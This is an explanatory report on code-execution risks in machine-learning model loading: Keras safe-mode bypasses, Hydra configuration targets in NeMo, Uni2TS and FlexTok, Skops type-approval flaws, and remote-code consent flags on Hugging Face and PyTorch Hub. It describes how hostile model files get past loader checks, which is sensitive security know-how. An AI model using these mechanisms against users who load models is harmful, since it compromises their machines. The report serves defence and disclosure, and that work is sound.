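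A third approved layer, `StringLookup`, could be abused without running any code. It converts words to numbers using a vocabulary, which a developer can supply as a list or as a file's location. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-12058* (2025), an attacker could put any path on the victim's machine in a model, and Keras would read that file during loading. The attacker could also use a remote address to make the victim's machine send a network request. If the machine is a server inside a company, the request may reach internal systems that the attacker can't contact directly.

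According to the release notes, as reproduced by the tracking site NewReleases, the developers addressed this in version 3.12.0 by saving the vocabulary itself in the `.keras` archive. Keras used to save only the path when a developer had loaded a vocabulary from a file. The change removes the need for a legitimate model to refer to anything outside its archive, so the loader can refuse such references with less inconvenience to users.

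The next flaw, CVE-2026-1462, involved `TFSMLayer`, which lets a Keras model use a TensorFlow SavedModel from outside the archive as one of its layers. The layer stores the path to that model. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2547* (2026) explains that Keras loaded the external model even with safe mode on. The attacker's operations ran at inference instead of during loading. The attacker also needed a SavedModel in a location the victim's machine could read, which made the attack somewhat harder than sending a single file.

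According to NewReleases' *pypi Keras 3.13.2*, the developers made safe mode refuse `TFSMLayer` altogether instead of trying to inspect the SavedModel for dangerous operations, so a user who needs the layer must turn safe mode off. The same release also blocked links from HDF5 files to data elsewhere on the machine. OSV's version list may be misleading because it lists 3.12.1 and later 3.12 releases as affected, although NewReleases' *pypi keras 3.12.1* shows that 3.12.1 includes the same `TFSMLayer` fix.

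### When safe mode is neither on nor off

Some programs rebuild Keras layers without `load_model`. A format converter, for example, may read a layer's settings and call `keras.layers.deserialize` directly. On July 3, 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12481 keras* (2026) recorded a flaw in Keras 3.14.0 that affected this call, the function for copying a model, and direct calls to the Lambda layer's own rebuilding method.

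The cause was a mishandled empty value. During an ordinary load, Keras sets safe mode to true or false, and each layer's code can check that setting. Outside such a load, the setting is `None`, Python's empty value. The Lambda layer's code checked first for an explicit instruction, then for the general setting, and raised an error only if the result counted as true. Python treats `None` as false in such a test, so Keras rebuilt the stored bytecode for a program that had never set safe mode, just as it would for one that had deliberately turned it off.

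According to Corgea's comparison of the source code, the fix in 3.15.0 turns safe mode off only if its value is exactly `False`, and treats everything else, including `None`, as on. Security engineers call this *failing closed*, meaning that the program refuses when information is missing. The new rule protects against more than the reported case, because safe mode will also stay on if a programmer forgets the option in a future function.

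The sources disagree about which older versions have the flaw. Corgea is confident only about 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, whose code it read. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) lists all versions before 3.12.3 and versions 3.13.0 to 3.14.1. Its list begins with 0.2.0, released long before safe mode existed. Versions that predate safe mode can't have this flaw, but they are still unsafe because they have no protection against stored lambdas.

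`TorchModuleWrapper` had a similar problem. After the 2025 fix, it still read unrestricted pickle data if a program rebuilt the layer directly and safe mode was unset. OSV's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) records this as CVE-2026-12484, but its description lists 3.15.0 as vulnerable while its version table lists 3.15.0 as the release with the fix. The table is probably right, because GitHub reviewed the entry in August, some weeks after it first appeared, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3634* (2026) has the same table. Still, anyone who rebuilds these layers from untrusted settings would be wise to set safe mode explicitly, even in 3.15.0.

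The 2026 flaws affect fewer people than CVE-2025-1550 did, because `load_model` has safe mode on by default. Corgea argues that the exposed programs are still common and often valuable targets, such as notebook servers with cloud credentials and automated jobs that convert other people's models. It doesn't measure how common they are.

Keras has also had flaws in how it unpacks archives, which safe mode was not designed to address. GitLab's *CVE-2025-12060* (2025) describes one in `get_file`, the function used in the earlier download attack. Keras checked the paths in a downloaded archive, but an attacker could use a crafted link to bypass the check and write files outside the intended folder. OSV's *OESA-2026-3235* (August 2026) reports another path traversal flaw in the unpacking functions of versions before 3.14.0. NewReleases' *github keras-team/keras v3.12.2*, the notes for a later maintenance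 release, lists more fixes to the same checks, including for `.keras` files. An attacker who can write outside the folder may be able to run code later, so even a loader that refuses all stored Python must handle ordinary files correctly.

### What users expect and what they install

In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, most of the 53 respondents stopped worrying about code execution once safe mode was on. Eight still worried, including four of the nine who had named security as their main field, compared with about one in eleven of the other respondents.

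The researchers recruited people through social media and by contacting academic and industry practitioners directly. They didn't reveal that the study was about security, and they offered other reasons for discomfort, such as biased data and ethical concerns. Respondents were therefore less likely to mention code execution just because the researchers seemed interested in it. The rise in comfort was very unlikely to be due to chance, according to a statistical test.

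The test doesn't show that the 62 people who completed the survey resemble Keras users in general, and the researchers call the results only indicative. Respondents also rated two scripts that differed only in one option, and the comparison may have encouraged them to give different scores. In everyday work, many people would call `load_model` without mentioning safe mode and might not think about it. The survey asked people about scripts and didn't test whether they would load a suspicious model.

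A comparison with PyTorch suggests that the name "safe mode" has some effect. The survey also included two PyTorch scripts, one with `weights_only` off and one with it on. Average comfort rose from 5.9 to 7.0, and the number worried about code execution fell from 28 to 13. `weights_only=True` is more restrictive than Keras safe mode, since it doesn't have to rebuild a whole model, but comfort rose more with safe mode, whose name suggests more protection. Another possible explanation, which the researchers also raise, is that the PyTorch script required users to supply the architecture separately, possibly from shared code, and some may reasonably have seen that as a risk.

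Many people also install versions that lack the later fixes. Digregorio and colleagues counted downloads in March 2025, in the weeks before 3.9.1 came out, when 3.9.0 should have had its greatest advantage. Two versions from 2023, 2.15.0 and 2.13.1, were still popular. Apart from 3.9.0, no 3.x version exceeded 500,000 downloads.

Those two older versions do have safe mode, so they refuse a `.keras` file with a stored lambda. But they don't check HDF5 files, and the later advisories list no corrected 2.x release. For CVE-2026-12481, OSV lists every 2.x version as affected, and the oldest release with the fix is 3.12.3. Projects on Keras 2 must therefore move to a new major version to get the fix, which can mean changing code and retesting models. The developers have made updating easier for people on 3.12 by backporting security fixes to that line.

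Download figures are a poor measure of how many people use a package, because an automated build may download it hundreds of times and a single download may serve a whole company. The researchers also don't know how many of those installations ever loaded a stranger's model. Their data cover only three weeks, more than a year before the latest fixes. They are good evidence that old versions were still heavily used in early 2025, but a poor basis for estimating how many users are at risk today.

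### Repeated failures, smaller openings

Google's security team concluded that safe mode is too unreliable to count as a security boundary. The history partly supports that view, because most of the flaws came from legitimate features rather than careless programming in the check itself. Downloading a file, wrapping a PyTorch component and reading a vocabulary each became dangerous once a model file could supply their inputs. Keras has many such features and its developers keep adding more, so a list of known dangerous functions will always be somewhat out of date.

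Polkovnichenko's proposal to refuse every Lambda layer would have stopped the published download attack and the Lambda-based attack that turned off safe mode, but not attacks through the flaws in `TorchModuleWrapper`, `StringLookup` or `TFSMLayer`, which are not Lambda layers. A loader needs a rule for every layer it can build, covering whether that layer can run code, open a file or contact another machine.

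But the fixes have made attacks harder. In early 2025, a model file could name almost any function in the victim's Python installation. After 3.9 it had to use a Keras function, and after 3.11.0 it generally needed an object that Keras was designed to save. CVE-2025-49655, fixed in 3.11.3, is the last CVE in the table that let an attacker run code immediately through an ordinary `load_model` call with default settings. The `StringLookup` flaw exposed files and network access, the `TFSMLayer` attack needed a second model and ran later, and the two mistakes with unset options affected programs that rebuilt layers directly.

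Some of the fixes also address a class of errors. Treating an unset safe mode option as on will prevent similar oversights, and saving vocabularies inside the archive removes a reason to open outside files. The blocklist of individual utilities offers much less assurance because it covers only functions someone has already thought of.

JFrog argues that patching individual flaws is not enough and recommends sandboxing and scanning. It sells security software, so it has a commercial interest in that advice, but its bypass of the 3.9 allowlist is good evidence that patches are insufficient. The absence of a newer bypass through `load_model` is encouraging, though it may partly reflect how hard researchers have looked. For now, the evidence supports using a current version with safe mode on as a precaution against stored Python code, and running an untrusted Keras model in isolation if a compromise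 of the machine would do serious harm.

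## Is a configuration file only data? Settings that name Python functions

Some configuration files name a Python class or function, which the loader then calls. The first safe-mode bypass in Keras used such a name in `config.json`. Research libraries often use configuration files this way, sometimes for models whose weights are in safetensors.

### From a name to a function call

Python programs refer to objects by dotted names. In `my_app.Optimizer`, for example, `my_app` is a module and `Optimizer` is a class inside it. A loader that takes such names from a file works in four steps:

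1. It reads the file, usually written in JSON or YAML (another plain-text notation for settings), into a dictionary.
2. It finds the dotted name under an agreed key and imports the module.
3. It looks up the class or function in that module.
4. It calls what it found, using other settings from the file as arguments.

Hydra, an open-source configuration library that Meta maintains, does this with a function called `instantiate()`. The agreed key is `_target_`, as in this example from Hydra's documentation:

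```yaml
optimizer:
  _target_: my_app.Optimizer
  algo: SGD
  lr: 0.01
```

An optimizer is the part of a training program that adjusts the weights. Here Hydra creates one that uses the SGD algorithm with a learning rate of 0.01. A researcher can try a different optimizer by changing the name in the file, without editing the program. Someone running fifty experiments can keep fifty short files instead of fifty versions of the code, and each file records the settings that experiment used.

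Entries can also contain other entries. In a longer example, the settings for a trainer include an optimizer and a dataset, each with its own `_target_`. Hydra creates those two objects and passes them to the trainer, so a single call creates all three.

The name under `_target_` can also belong to a function. Another example in the documentation calls Python's built-in `len` function on a list of three numbers, which returns 3. That call is harmless, but functions that delete files or run system commands have dotted names too. Because entries can be nested, the result of one call can become an argument to the next. The notation has no loops or conditions of its own, but an attacker can still use them if the file can call a function that runs Python code supplied as text.

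Other libraries have copied the idea. According to PyTorch's documentation, torchtune, a PyTorch library for fine-tuning language models, has a version based on Hydra's that uses `_component_` as the key. This isn't dangerous when researchers write their own configuration files, since they could have written the same calls in Python, but it becomes dangerous when a library applies the same function to a stranger's file.

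### Three libraries that passed model settings to Hydra

In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three libraries that did this: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three took settings from a downloaded model and passed them to `instantiate()` without checking which function they named. Their developers used `instantiate()` only to create objects from library classes, and seem to have overlooked that it accepts any function. The name may have contributed to the mistake, because Hydra provides the same function under two names and recommends `instantiate` for creating objects and `call` for running functions. A programmer who has seen only the first could easily assume that it is limited to classes.

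**NeMo** is a framework for building AI models. A `.nemo` file is an archive that contains the weights and a settings file, `model_config.yaml`. NeMo passed those settings to Hydra before it began to set up the model. PyTorch's restricted pickle reader protects the weights but doesn't read the YAML file, so it could not stop an attack through the settings. Models that NeMo downloaded from Hugging Face by name were equally dangerous, because it loads them through the same code. The flaw, CVE-2025-23304, appears to date back to at least 2020.

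NVIDIA fixed it in version 2.3.2. NeMo now checks each `_target_` in the settings, including nested ones, in two stages. It first compares the beginning of the name with an allowlist of packages, such as NeMo and PyTorch. It then imports the object and checks its class and the module it really comes from. The second stage matters because an imported Python module can be reached through the name of the module that imported it. If a NeMo source file imports Python's operating-system module, a name that begins with `nemo` can lead to a function that runs system commands. That name passes the first stage, but the function fails the second because it comes from a module unrelated to NeMo.

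**Uni2TS** supports models that forecast time series. It stores their weights only in safetensors and their settings in `config.json`. According to Unit 42, Hugging Face's libraries normally handle such a file safely because they pass simple JSON values to a fixed set of classes (although Transformers has had separate flaws in some of its configuration fields). But a developer who writes a custom model class can register a *coder*, a function that converts one setting before the class receives it. Uni2TS registered one for the setting that describes the probability distribution of the model's forecasts, and this coder called `instantiate()`.

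A hostile `config.json` could therefore run code as soon as someone loaded the model. The consent flag for remote code offered no protection, because the repository didn't need to contain any Python files. The attacker only had to name functions already on the victim's machine. On July 31, 2025, Salesforce deployed a fix for the flaw (CVE-2026-22584) that permits only modules on an explicit list.

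FlexTok, which encodes images for use by AI models, could run an attacker's code from a single safetensors file, even though the format stores only arrays and text. The file's header can include a section called `__metadata__`, which holds only labelled text strings. FlexTok's configuration includes lists, so its developers wrote the lists as text in Python's notation.

To load a model, FlexTok converted this text back into lists and dictionaries with a standard Python function. That function accepts only plain values and does not run code, although a hostile string can make it crash or use up the computer's memory. FlexTok then passed the result to `instantiate()`. An attacker could put a function's name and arguments in the header. The safetensors reader would return them as text, the conversion would turn the text into an ordinary dictionary, and Hydra would call the function.

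This flaw is consistent with the safetensors audit that EleutherAI reported. The auditors examined the format and its software, and the flaw was in how another program used strings from the file. Still, the `.safetensors` extension guarantees less than a user might think.

FlexTok's developers fixed the problem in June 2025 by parsing the configuration as YAML and passing Hydra only classes on an allowlist. They also added a warning to the documentation that FlexTok executes strings stored in model files as code, and that people should load only models from sources they trust. The warning suggests that they don't consider the allowlist a complete defence.

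Models that use the three libraries have been downloaded tens of millions of times from Hugging Face. NeMo probably accounts for most of those downloads, since Salesforce's models have hundreds of thousands and FlexTok's have tens of thousands. Over 700 models use NeMo's format, including NVIDIA's popular Parakeet. The download counts show how many people could have been exposed if someone had published a hostile variant. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious model that used any of the flaws. Palo Alto Networks sells the scanner that discovered the flaws, so it has an interest in emphasising the danger, but NVIDIA, Salesforce and the FlexTok developers all changed their code in response.

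The researchers also thought that an attack would be easy to disguise. Developers constantly publish modified versions of well-known models, and many of them have no connection to an established institution. An attacker could do the same, claim some improvement and add a malicious entry to the settings. At the time, Hugging Face did not make this metadata easy to inspect or flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe. Palo Alto Networks now has a scanning rule for suspicious Hydra targets in both kinds of file, which it describes in *PAIT EXDIR 101*.

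In October 2025, the researchers counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra. Many of these may be safe, since a library can use Hydra only for its own training settings and never apply it to a downloaded file. A change to Hydra could protect all the vulnerable libraries, which otherwise each need their own fix.

### Repairing Hydra itself

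Whether the flaw was Hydra's is debatable. `instantiate()` is meant to call whatever function the configuration names. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* notes that Hydra is not a network service, and that an attacker can reach this function only through a program or user that gives it untrusted settings. On that view, NVIDIA, Salesforce and the FlexTok team misused a tool that worked as designed.

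Hydra's developers still took on part of the responsibility after Unit 42 identified the problem. They added a warning to the documentation and wrote a blocklist of dangerous functions, but had not released the blocklist as of January 2026. The flaw got its own identifier on August 21, 2026, sixteen months after Unit 42 notified the affected vendors. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists model loaders among the programs at risk and gives Hydra 1.3.4, which includes the blocklist, as the fixed version.

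This release doesn't fully fix the problem. Hydra's developers warn that the blocklist "is not a complete security boundary" and that people should use `instantiate()` only with trusted configurations. Unit 42 examined the list before its release and found it trivial to evade. Hydra compared the text of each name with a list of forbidden names before importing anything. But a Python function can have many names, because every module that imports it creates another path to it. Hydra's developers can't list them all, especially since some of these paths run through the program that is using Hydra. *CVE-2026-68508*, by another security company, SecureLayer7, makes the same criticism of the released version. Anyone with an old copy of NeMo should therefore upgrade NeMo rather than rely on a newer Hydra.

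Four more flaws in this library followed on October 6, 2026, all with high severity scores. They are listed on a catalogue page titled *hydra*, which mixes several unrelated products of that name. One entry covers bypasses of the blocklist that permit code execution. Another refers to "mutable" policy sets, which suggests that an attacker could change the rules while the program was running, much as a hostile Keras model could turn off safe mode. The other two concern different settings that can name functions, one in the configuration for logging (the record a program keeps of its activity) and one in Hydra's support for Optuna, a tool that searches for good training settings. A library may look up functions in several places, and each one needs a check.

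Hydra's developers plan to replace the blocklist with an allowlist. The allowlist is part of version 1.4, which was still a release candidate in November 2026. A programmer lists, individually or by package, the functions and classes that a configuration may name. Hydra's *Execution whitelist* stresses that this list must come from trusted Python code, because otherwise a hostile configuration could approve its own functions. Functions in Python's standard library need individual entries, so a programmer can't allow the whole operating-system module with one line.

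Some functions would undermine any allowlist, because their purpose is to select something else. Python's `getattr`, for instance, takes an object and some text and returns the part of the object with that name. If a configuration could call `getattr`, the text would act as a second, unchecked `_target_`. According to Hydra's *Restricted targets*, Hydra 1.4 blocks `getattr` even if a programmer has put it on the allowlist. It also blocks Python's text-formatting methods as targets, because a formatting pattern can read the parts of an object.

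The allowlist controls which functions can run, but not what they do. If a programmer approves a function that starts other programs, the configuration can specify which program to start. The developers therefore recommend writing narrow functions when a configuration should control only a limited operation. They also warn about approving a whole package, because the entry covers every module under that name, including any that other installed software has added.

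Large programs often include a framework that calls Hydra internally, and the framework's developers can't know which classes each application will need. Hydra's *instantiate target whitelist* gives an example in which the framework permits its own classes and the application adds the ones it trusts. Splitting the work this way makes an allowlist more practical, but somebody still has to write one for each program.

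In Hydra 1.4, programs can still run without an allowlist, although the developers discourage it. Version 1.5 will require programmers either to provide an allowlist or to explicitly turn off the checks with the option `UNSAFE_DISABLE_EXECUTION_CHECKS`. The name makes the risk clear to the programmer who calls Hydra, but someone who loads a downloaded model through that programmer's library may never know that the checks are off.

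### Skops and approval by the user

Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models, lets the person loading a model decide part of the allowlist. A `.skops` file is a ZIP archive whose `schema.json` describes the model as a tree of objects, types, functions and methods. Skops trusts some types by default. To approve others, the user calls `get_untrusted_types()`, reviews the names it returns and passes the approved ones to `load()`. Loading fails if the file needs anything else.

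The user can make a good decision only if the names match what Skops will load. Digregorio and colleagues found two flaws that caused mismatches.

The first, CVE-2025-54412, involved Python's `operator` module, which provides functions for basic operations such as addition. In `schema.json`, the entry for one of these functions had a module field and a class field, which Skops joined to make the name it checked and showed to the user. But when Skops loaded the function, it ignored the module field and always looked in `operator`. An attacker could therefore write a reassuring module name in the file while Skops loaded a different function from `operator`. One function in that module calls any function passed to it, which is enough to run commands. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) notes that such an attack needs only "minimal and misleading trusted types".

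CVE-2025-54413 involved methods, which are functions attached to an object. Skops checked the fields for the object's module and class, but a third field determined which part of the object it fetched. An attacker could start with a permitted object and use the third field repeatedly to move through connected objects until they reached Python's built-in functions for running code. The user would see only a familiar declared type, such as an integer. The attacker could set this to any text because Skops checked it and then never used it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54413* (2025) calls this flaw the more severe of the two because it depends less on which types the user trusts.

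The Skops developers fixed both flaws in version 0.12.0. An `operator` entry must now give `operator` as its module. For a method, the declared module and class must match the actual object, and the list the user reviews includes the method's name. The user can now see what Skops will fetch, but still has to judge whether it is dangerous.

A third flaw, CVE-2025-54886, bypassed the approval process altogether. Skops may load a model to generate its *model card*, a page of documentation. If the file was a ZIP archive, Skops used its own loader with the usual checks. Otherwise it switched without warning to joblib, a library that uses pickle. It chose the loader based on the file's contents, not its extension, so an attacker could give a malicious pickle file the extension `.skops`.

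The Keras developers had dealt with a similar gap by extending safe mode to HDF5 files. Skops 0.13.0 instead made the model-card function reject pickle unless the user passes the `allow_pickle` option. The Skops solution is simpler and easier to verify because it rejects the whole format by default, but users who turn the option on get no protection from joblib.

### Allowlists, blocklists and approval as repairs

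A blocklist is the easiest of these repairs to add to existing software, because programs that don't use a forbidden function continue to work. But its mistakes are the hardest to notice. If developers leave out a dangerous function, nothing seems wrong until a researcher or an attacker uses it. By contrast, leaving a legitimate class off an allowlist stops a model from loading, so developers are likely to hear about it from ordinary users.

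Keras 3.9's allowlist checked only the package name. NeMo's is stronger because it also checks the imported object. With either allowlist, developers still have to review what each permitted class could do with hostile arguments, which is realistic for a dozen classes but much harder for several large packages.

User approval is the most flexible option because it can admit types the library's developers don't know about. But it leaves the decision to someone who may know little about Python's internals and wants the model to load. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed people only about Keras and PyTorch options, so their study doesn't show how well users judge a list of type names. Skops would protect more people if the list were usually empty, because any name on it would then stand out.

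A loader can avoid much of this trouble if its files don't contain Python names. XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can save a model as JSON that contains no executable code. This works because all XGBoost models have the same basic structure, and the library supplies the code for it. Digregorio and colleagues use such comparisons to argue that a format's risk depends on how much it can express, whether or not it is written in JSON.

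But XGBoost's JSON file omits some training settings, and its developers recommend pickle to people who need to keep them, which brings back the original risk. Accepting Python names is easier to justify in research frameworks like NeMo, because their users constantly try new components. Uni2TS had less need for them, because it used Hydra to decode only one setting, the type of probability distribution. Its developers could have offered a short list of distributions and written the code for each one.

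## Does asking for consent work? Remote code flags on model hubs

Researchers often publish a model before anyone has added its architecture to the Transformers library, as happened with DeepSeek-V3. In a January 2025 log on Hugging Face, an application failed to load the model because the repository "contains custom code which must be executed to correctly load the model". Until the library's developers added their own version of that code, anyone loading the model through Transformers had to accept Python from its repository by setting the consent flag. Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* now lists `deepseek_v3` among the supported architectures.

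Flaws in the loader have sometimes let a repository run code after the user refused. Even without such flaws, the flag protects users only if they understand what they are agreeing to and can realistically decline.

### From `auto_map` to a running class

Hugging Face's *Sharing custom models* uses ResNet, an image-recognition architecture, to show how an author publishes custom code. The author writes one Python file for the model's settings and another that wraps an existing ResNet class so that Transformers can load it. After the author registers these classes, a single upload command sends both files to the Hub with the weights. It also writes the `auto_map` entry in `config.json` that links the model to its code.

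The loader does the reverse. Hugging Face (2021) has revised its code several times, and in version 5 of Transformers it works roughly as follows once the user has consented:

1. It reads a class reference from `auto_map`, such as `modeling.MyBertModel`, and splits it into a file name and a class name. The reference may also begin with the name of another repository, in which case the code comes from there.
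2. It downloads the Python file and lists the outside packages that the file imports. If one of them is missing, loading stops with an error message that includes a `pip install` command for it.
3. It copies the file into a *module cache*, a folder on the user's machine from which Python can import code. It also fetches any other files in the repository that this one imports.
4. It imports the file, which runs the top-level statements, and picks out the class.

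The loader can go through these steps separately for the configuration, the tokenizer and the model, so one repository may supply several programs. Each copy in the module cache is stored in a folder named after the repository and the *commit hash*, which identifies one exact version of the repository's contents. For a model already on the user's disk, the loader uses a hash of the source files instead, so edited code doesn't get mixed up with an older copy.

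The `pip install` command in the second step can be risky, because installing a package can run code and the model's author chose the package names.

### What the user sees

The flag's documented default is `False`, but leaving the flag out and setting it to `False` have different effects. With `False`, the loader raises an error if the model can only run with the repository's code. If the user leaves the flag out, the loader uses the library's implementation without asking, if there is one. Otherwise, it shows a link to the repository and asks whether to run the custom code.

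The user has 15 seconds to answer. Pressing Enter counts as no, and the loader raises an error if the time runs out. Some operating systems lack the timer function the prompt needs, so the error appears immediately. A server has nobody at the keyboard to answer, and in the DeepSeek-V3 log the program fails after the prompt appears.

A user can type a letter in fifteen seconds but can't read the 86 kB of Python in the miniature DeepSeek repository. A careful user can decline, read the code and load the model again later. However, users can also skip the question in future by passing `trust_remote_code=True`, an option mentioned in the prompt and recommended in the error message. The loader doesn't save an earlier yes, so someone who uses the model every day has a good reason to write the flag into their program. From then on, the program runs whatever code is in the repository that day.

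### What pinning a revision protects

Users can limit that permission by *pinning* a revision, which means specifying the exact version of the repository to load. Without a pin, the loader takes the latest version from the main branch. Hugging Face describes pinning as "an extra layer of security", and its older guide strongly encourages it unless the user fully trusts the author. Pinning helps most when someone reads the code, approves it and pins its commit hash. The user then still gets the approved version if the author later adds malicious code or an attacker takes over the author's account.

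Pinning works only with a commit hash. The `revision` option also accepts a branch or tag, but a repository's owner can move either to different code.

Pinning a model's revision can also leave its code unpinned. If `auto_map` points to a second repository, `revision` fixes the weights and settings but not the Python, which the user has to pin separately with `code_revision`. This is easy to overlook. In the forum thread *How to avoid `trust_remote_code=True` for my models*, someone who had trained a variant of Microsoft's Phi-3 couldn't understand why it needed the flag, since the repository contained two safetensors files and no Python script. Its configuration probably still referred to code in Microsoft's repository, so a person inspecting the variant's files would not have seen that code.

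Even a correct pin doesn't make the code safe. If the pinned version is malicious, the user gets the same malicious code every time. The code may also download other files when it runs, and it depends on installed packages that the pin doesn't cover.

If a user hasn't pinned a version, the loader warns them when it downloads new Python files and advises them to check the files for malicious additions. It then imports the files without waiting for a response, so the code will probably have run before the user finishes reading the warning.

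### PyTorch Hub and a default that changed late

PyTorch Hub, PyTorch's own system for sharing models, depends on remote code even more heavily, because every model comes with code. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), an author adds a file called `hubconf.py` to a GitHub repository, with a Python function for each model. When a user calls `torch.hub.load()`, PyTorch downloads the repository, imports `hubconf.py` and calls the function for the chosen model. Users can load from any public repository, and Digregorio and colleagues found that PyTorch Hub doesn't scan the code or check its integrity.

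At first there was no consent flag. PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, the change that added `trust_repo`, acknowledged that the loader had simply assumed users trusted the repository. The default then took years to become protective:

| PyTorch version | Default | What happened with an unfamiliar repository |
|---|---|---|
| before 1.12 | no option | the code ran |
| 1.12 to 2.10 | `None` | a warning appeared and the code ran |
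| 2.11 onwards | `"check"` | the user has to confirm |

In older documentation, PyTorch's developers promised the stricter default for version 2.0, released in March 2023. They made the change in March 2026 with version 2.11, whose release notes list it among the changes that could break existing programs. That risk may explain the delay, since a program that runs unattended can't respond to a new prompt. Siddiq and colleagues date `trust_repo` to the launch of PyTorch Hub in 2019, but according to PyTorch's documentation it was added in version 1.12, from 2022. The Transformers flag is slightly older; the loader's source file has a 2021 copyright notice.

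PyTorch Hub, unlike Transformers, remembers approvals. It keeps a list of trusted repositories on the user's machine, and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* also lists four GitHub accounts as trusted owners, all connected with PyTorch or Meta. Fewer prompts may make people take the remaining ones more seriously. But users approve a repository, not a particular version. PyTorch reuses its downloaded copy until someone requests a fresh one, which can contain different code without triggering a new prompt. Pinning is also weaker than in Transformers, because users select a version by branch or tag.

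### How much custom code there is

Siddiq and colleagues narrowed a list of 15 model-sharing platforms to five whose models they could list and load with custom code through standard functions. The five were Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub, the China-based hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and OpenMMLab, a collection of mostly computer-vision models. The researchers counted a repository if it had a custom-code tag or contained a Python file with a characteristic name, such as one starting with `modeling_`. They counted everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

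| Platform | Share with custom code | Number with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

Users may encounter the consent flag often even though the percentages for the three large hubs are small. The study counted repositories, not downloads, and a few popular models can matter more than thousands of unused ones. About 64% of the custom models on Hugging Face generate text, which is also what many people go there for.

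The count may be too high in other ways. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 is counted because it contains custom code files, even though Transformers no longer needs them. Some repositories also appear on more than one platform. OpenCSG gained 3,863 repositories with custom code in August 2024, which the researchers attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites.

The researchers then worked out which files could run during loading. They started from the files that a loader imports first and used a program called JARVIS to trace which functions and modules those files could reach. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 were reachable, or about 52%. The rest were files such as old scripts and separate utilities. The true number may be somewhat higher, because Python programs can choose what to import while running, and a tool that only reads the code can miss those imports.

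### What the scanners found

Siddiq and colleagues ran four scanners on the reachable code. Three of them look for insecure programming, while YARA looks for text and byte patterns associated with known malware. These are the results for Hugging Face:

| Scanner | Repositories with alerts | Most common alert | Share of the scanner's alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | an `assert` statement | 78% |
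| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | use of NumPy in PyTorch code | 42% |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | a comparison that might reveal a secret through its timing | 98% |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | the signature of a 3D-graphics file format | 83% |

Most of these alerts are *code smells*, signs of careless or fragile programming that may be harmless. For example, `assert` statements stop a program when an assumption is false. Bandit reports them because Python has a mode that skips them, which makes them unreliable as security checks. In model code, they often just check that an array has the expected shape.

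Other alerts are probably mistakes. Bandit reported 10,097 possible hard-coded passwords, but it treats the word "token" in a variable name as a sign of a login credential, while in a tokenizer a token is a piece of text. The same confusion may account for many of CodeQL's 34,132 timing alerts, since code for language models often compares tokens.

Some findings are more serious. Semgrep reported 1,737 cases of unsafe deserialization, mainly involving pickle, and 494 uses of `eval`, a function that runs text as Python code. Both can expose users to attack even when the model's author is honest. For example, if a modeling file unpickles something from another website, whoever controls that website can run code on the user's machine. Bandit also raised 3,803 alerts about unsafe downloads from the Hub. Even if a user pins a repository, its code can fetch other files that aren't pinned.

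None of this is a good test for malice. The consent flag lets a repository's code do anything the user's account can do, so a hostile author doesn't need to exploit a bug. Ordinary code that reads a file and sends it somewhere would be enough, and a legitimate program might contain the same code.

YARA is the only one of the four tools designed to find malware, and it found no clear example. After the graphics format, its most common matches were signs that a program checks whether it is running inside a virtual machine. Malware sometimes does this to avoid analysis, but other software does it for innocent reasons. The paper's conclusion refers to these matches as malicious code, but its results section describes them more accurately as indicators and not evidence of embedded malware.

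### Few documented attacks

Documented attacks through a model's Python files are rare. According to Digregorio and colleagues, the research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face dealt with known weaknesses in deserialization. It also found nine malicious dataset scripts. These are the closest parallel to remote code, but they load training data, not models. Neither Digregorio and colleagues nor Siddiq and colleagues describe a modeling file that was used to attack the people who loaded it.

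This could mean that consent flags deter attackers, who can use a malicious pickle instead without asking permission. It could also mean that few people have looked. Siddiq and colleagues tried four more scanners, including the ones Hugging Face uses for general malware and for pickle, and found nothing in the reachable code. But those tools mostly examine stored model files, not Python source. A one-time survey of the Hub would also miss any repository that Hugging Face had already taken down. The evidence rules out widespread, obvious malware of the kinds that YARA recognises, but it provides little evidence about a targeted attack in a well-written modeling file.

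### What developers make of the flag

To learn how people understand consent flags, Siddiq and colleagues searched GitHub, Stack Overflow and the Hugging Face forums for the names of the two options. They kept 612 discussions: 297 proposed code changes, 222 issue reports, 39 Hugging Face threads, 27 GitHub discussions and 27 Stack Overflow posts. Two researchers judged which discussions were relevant and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A senior colleague settled their disagreements.

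Some developers thought the flag only let the library load metadata, not run code. Others confused it with pinning and believed that choosing a revision also granted consent, or that granting consent also fixed the revision. Many didn't know which parts of a repository would run, or whether anything isolated that code from the rest of the machine. Developers with any of these misunderstandings can set the flag without agreeing to what it does.

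Other developers understood the flag and wanted to avoid it. Some copied the repository and edited its files, or changed the library's internals to remove the consent check. A private copy protects against later changes by the author, much as a pin does, but it doesn't make unread code safer. Others asked for native support, which removes the need for the flag. The owner of the Phi-3 variant asked how to remove the requirement because it kept the model off a leaderboard. Someone replied that Phi-3 would have to become part of Transformers, which it did in version 4.40. Someone else then reported the same problem in the thread with Phi-3 Vision, a related model that handles images.

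The study shows what kinds of confusion exist but not how common they are. About 85% of the discussions were GitHub issues or proposed code changes, so they came mostly from people who build or maintain software. People rarely post when the flag works as they expected, and those who set it without thinking about it probably don't post either.

### Explicit permission, limited choice

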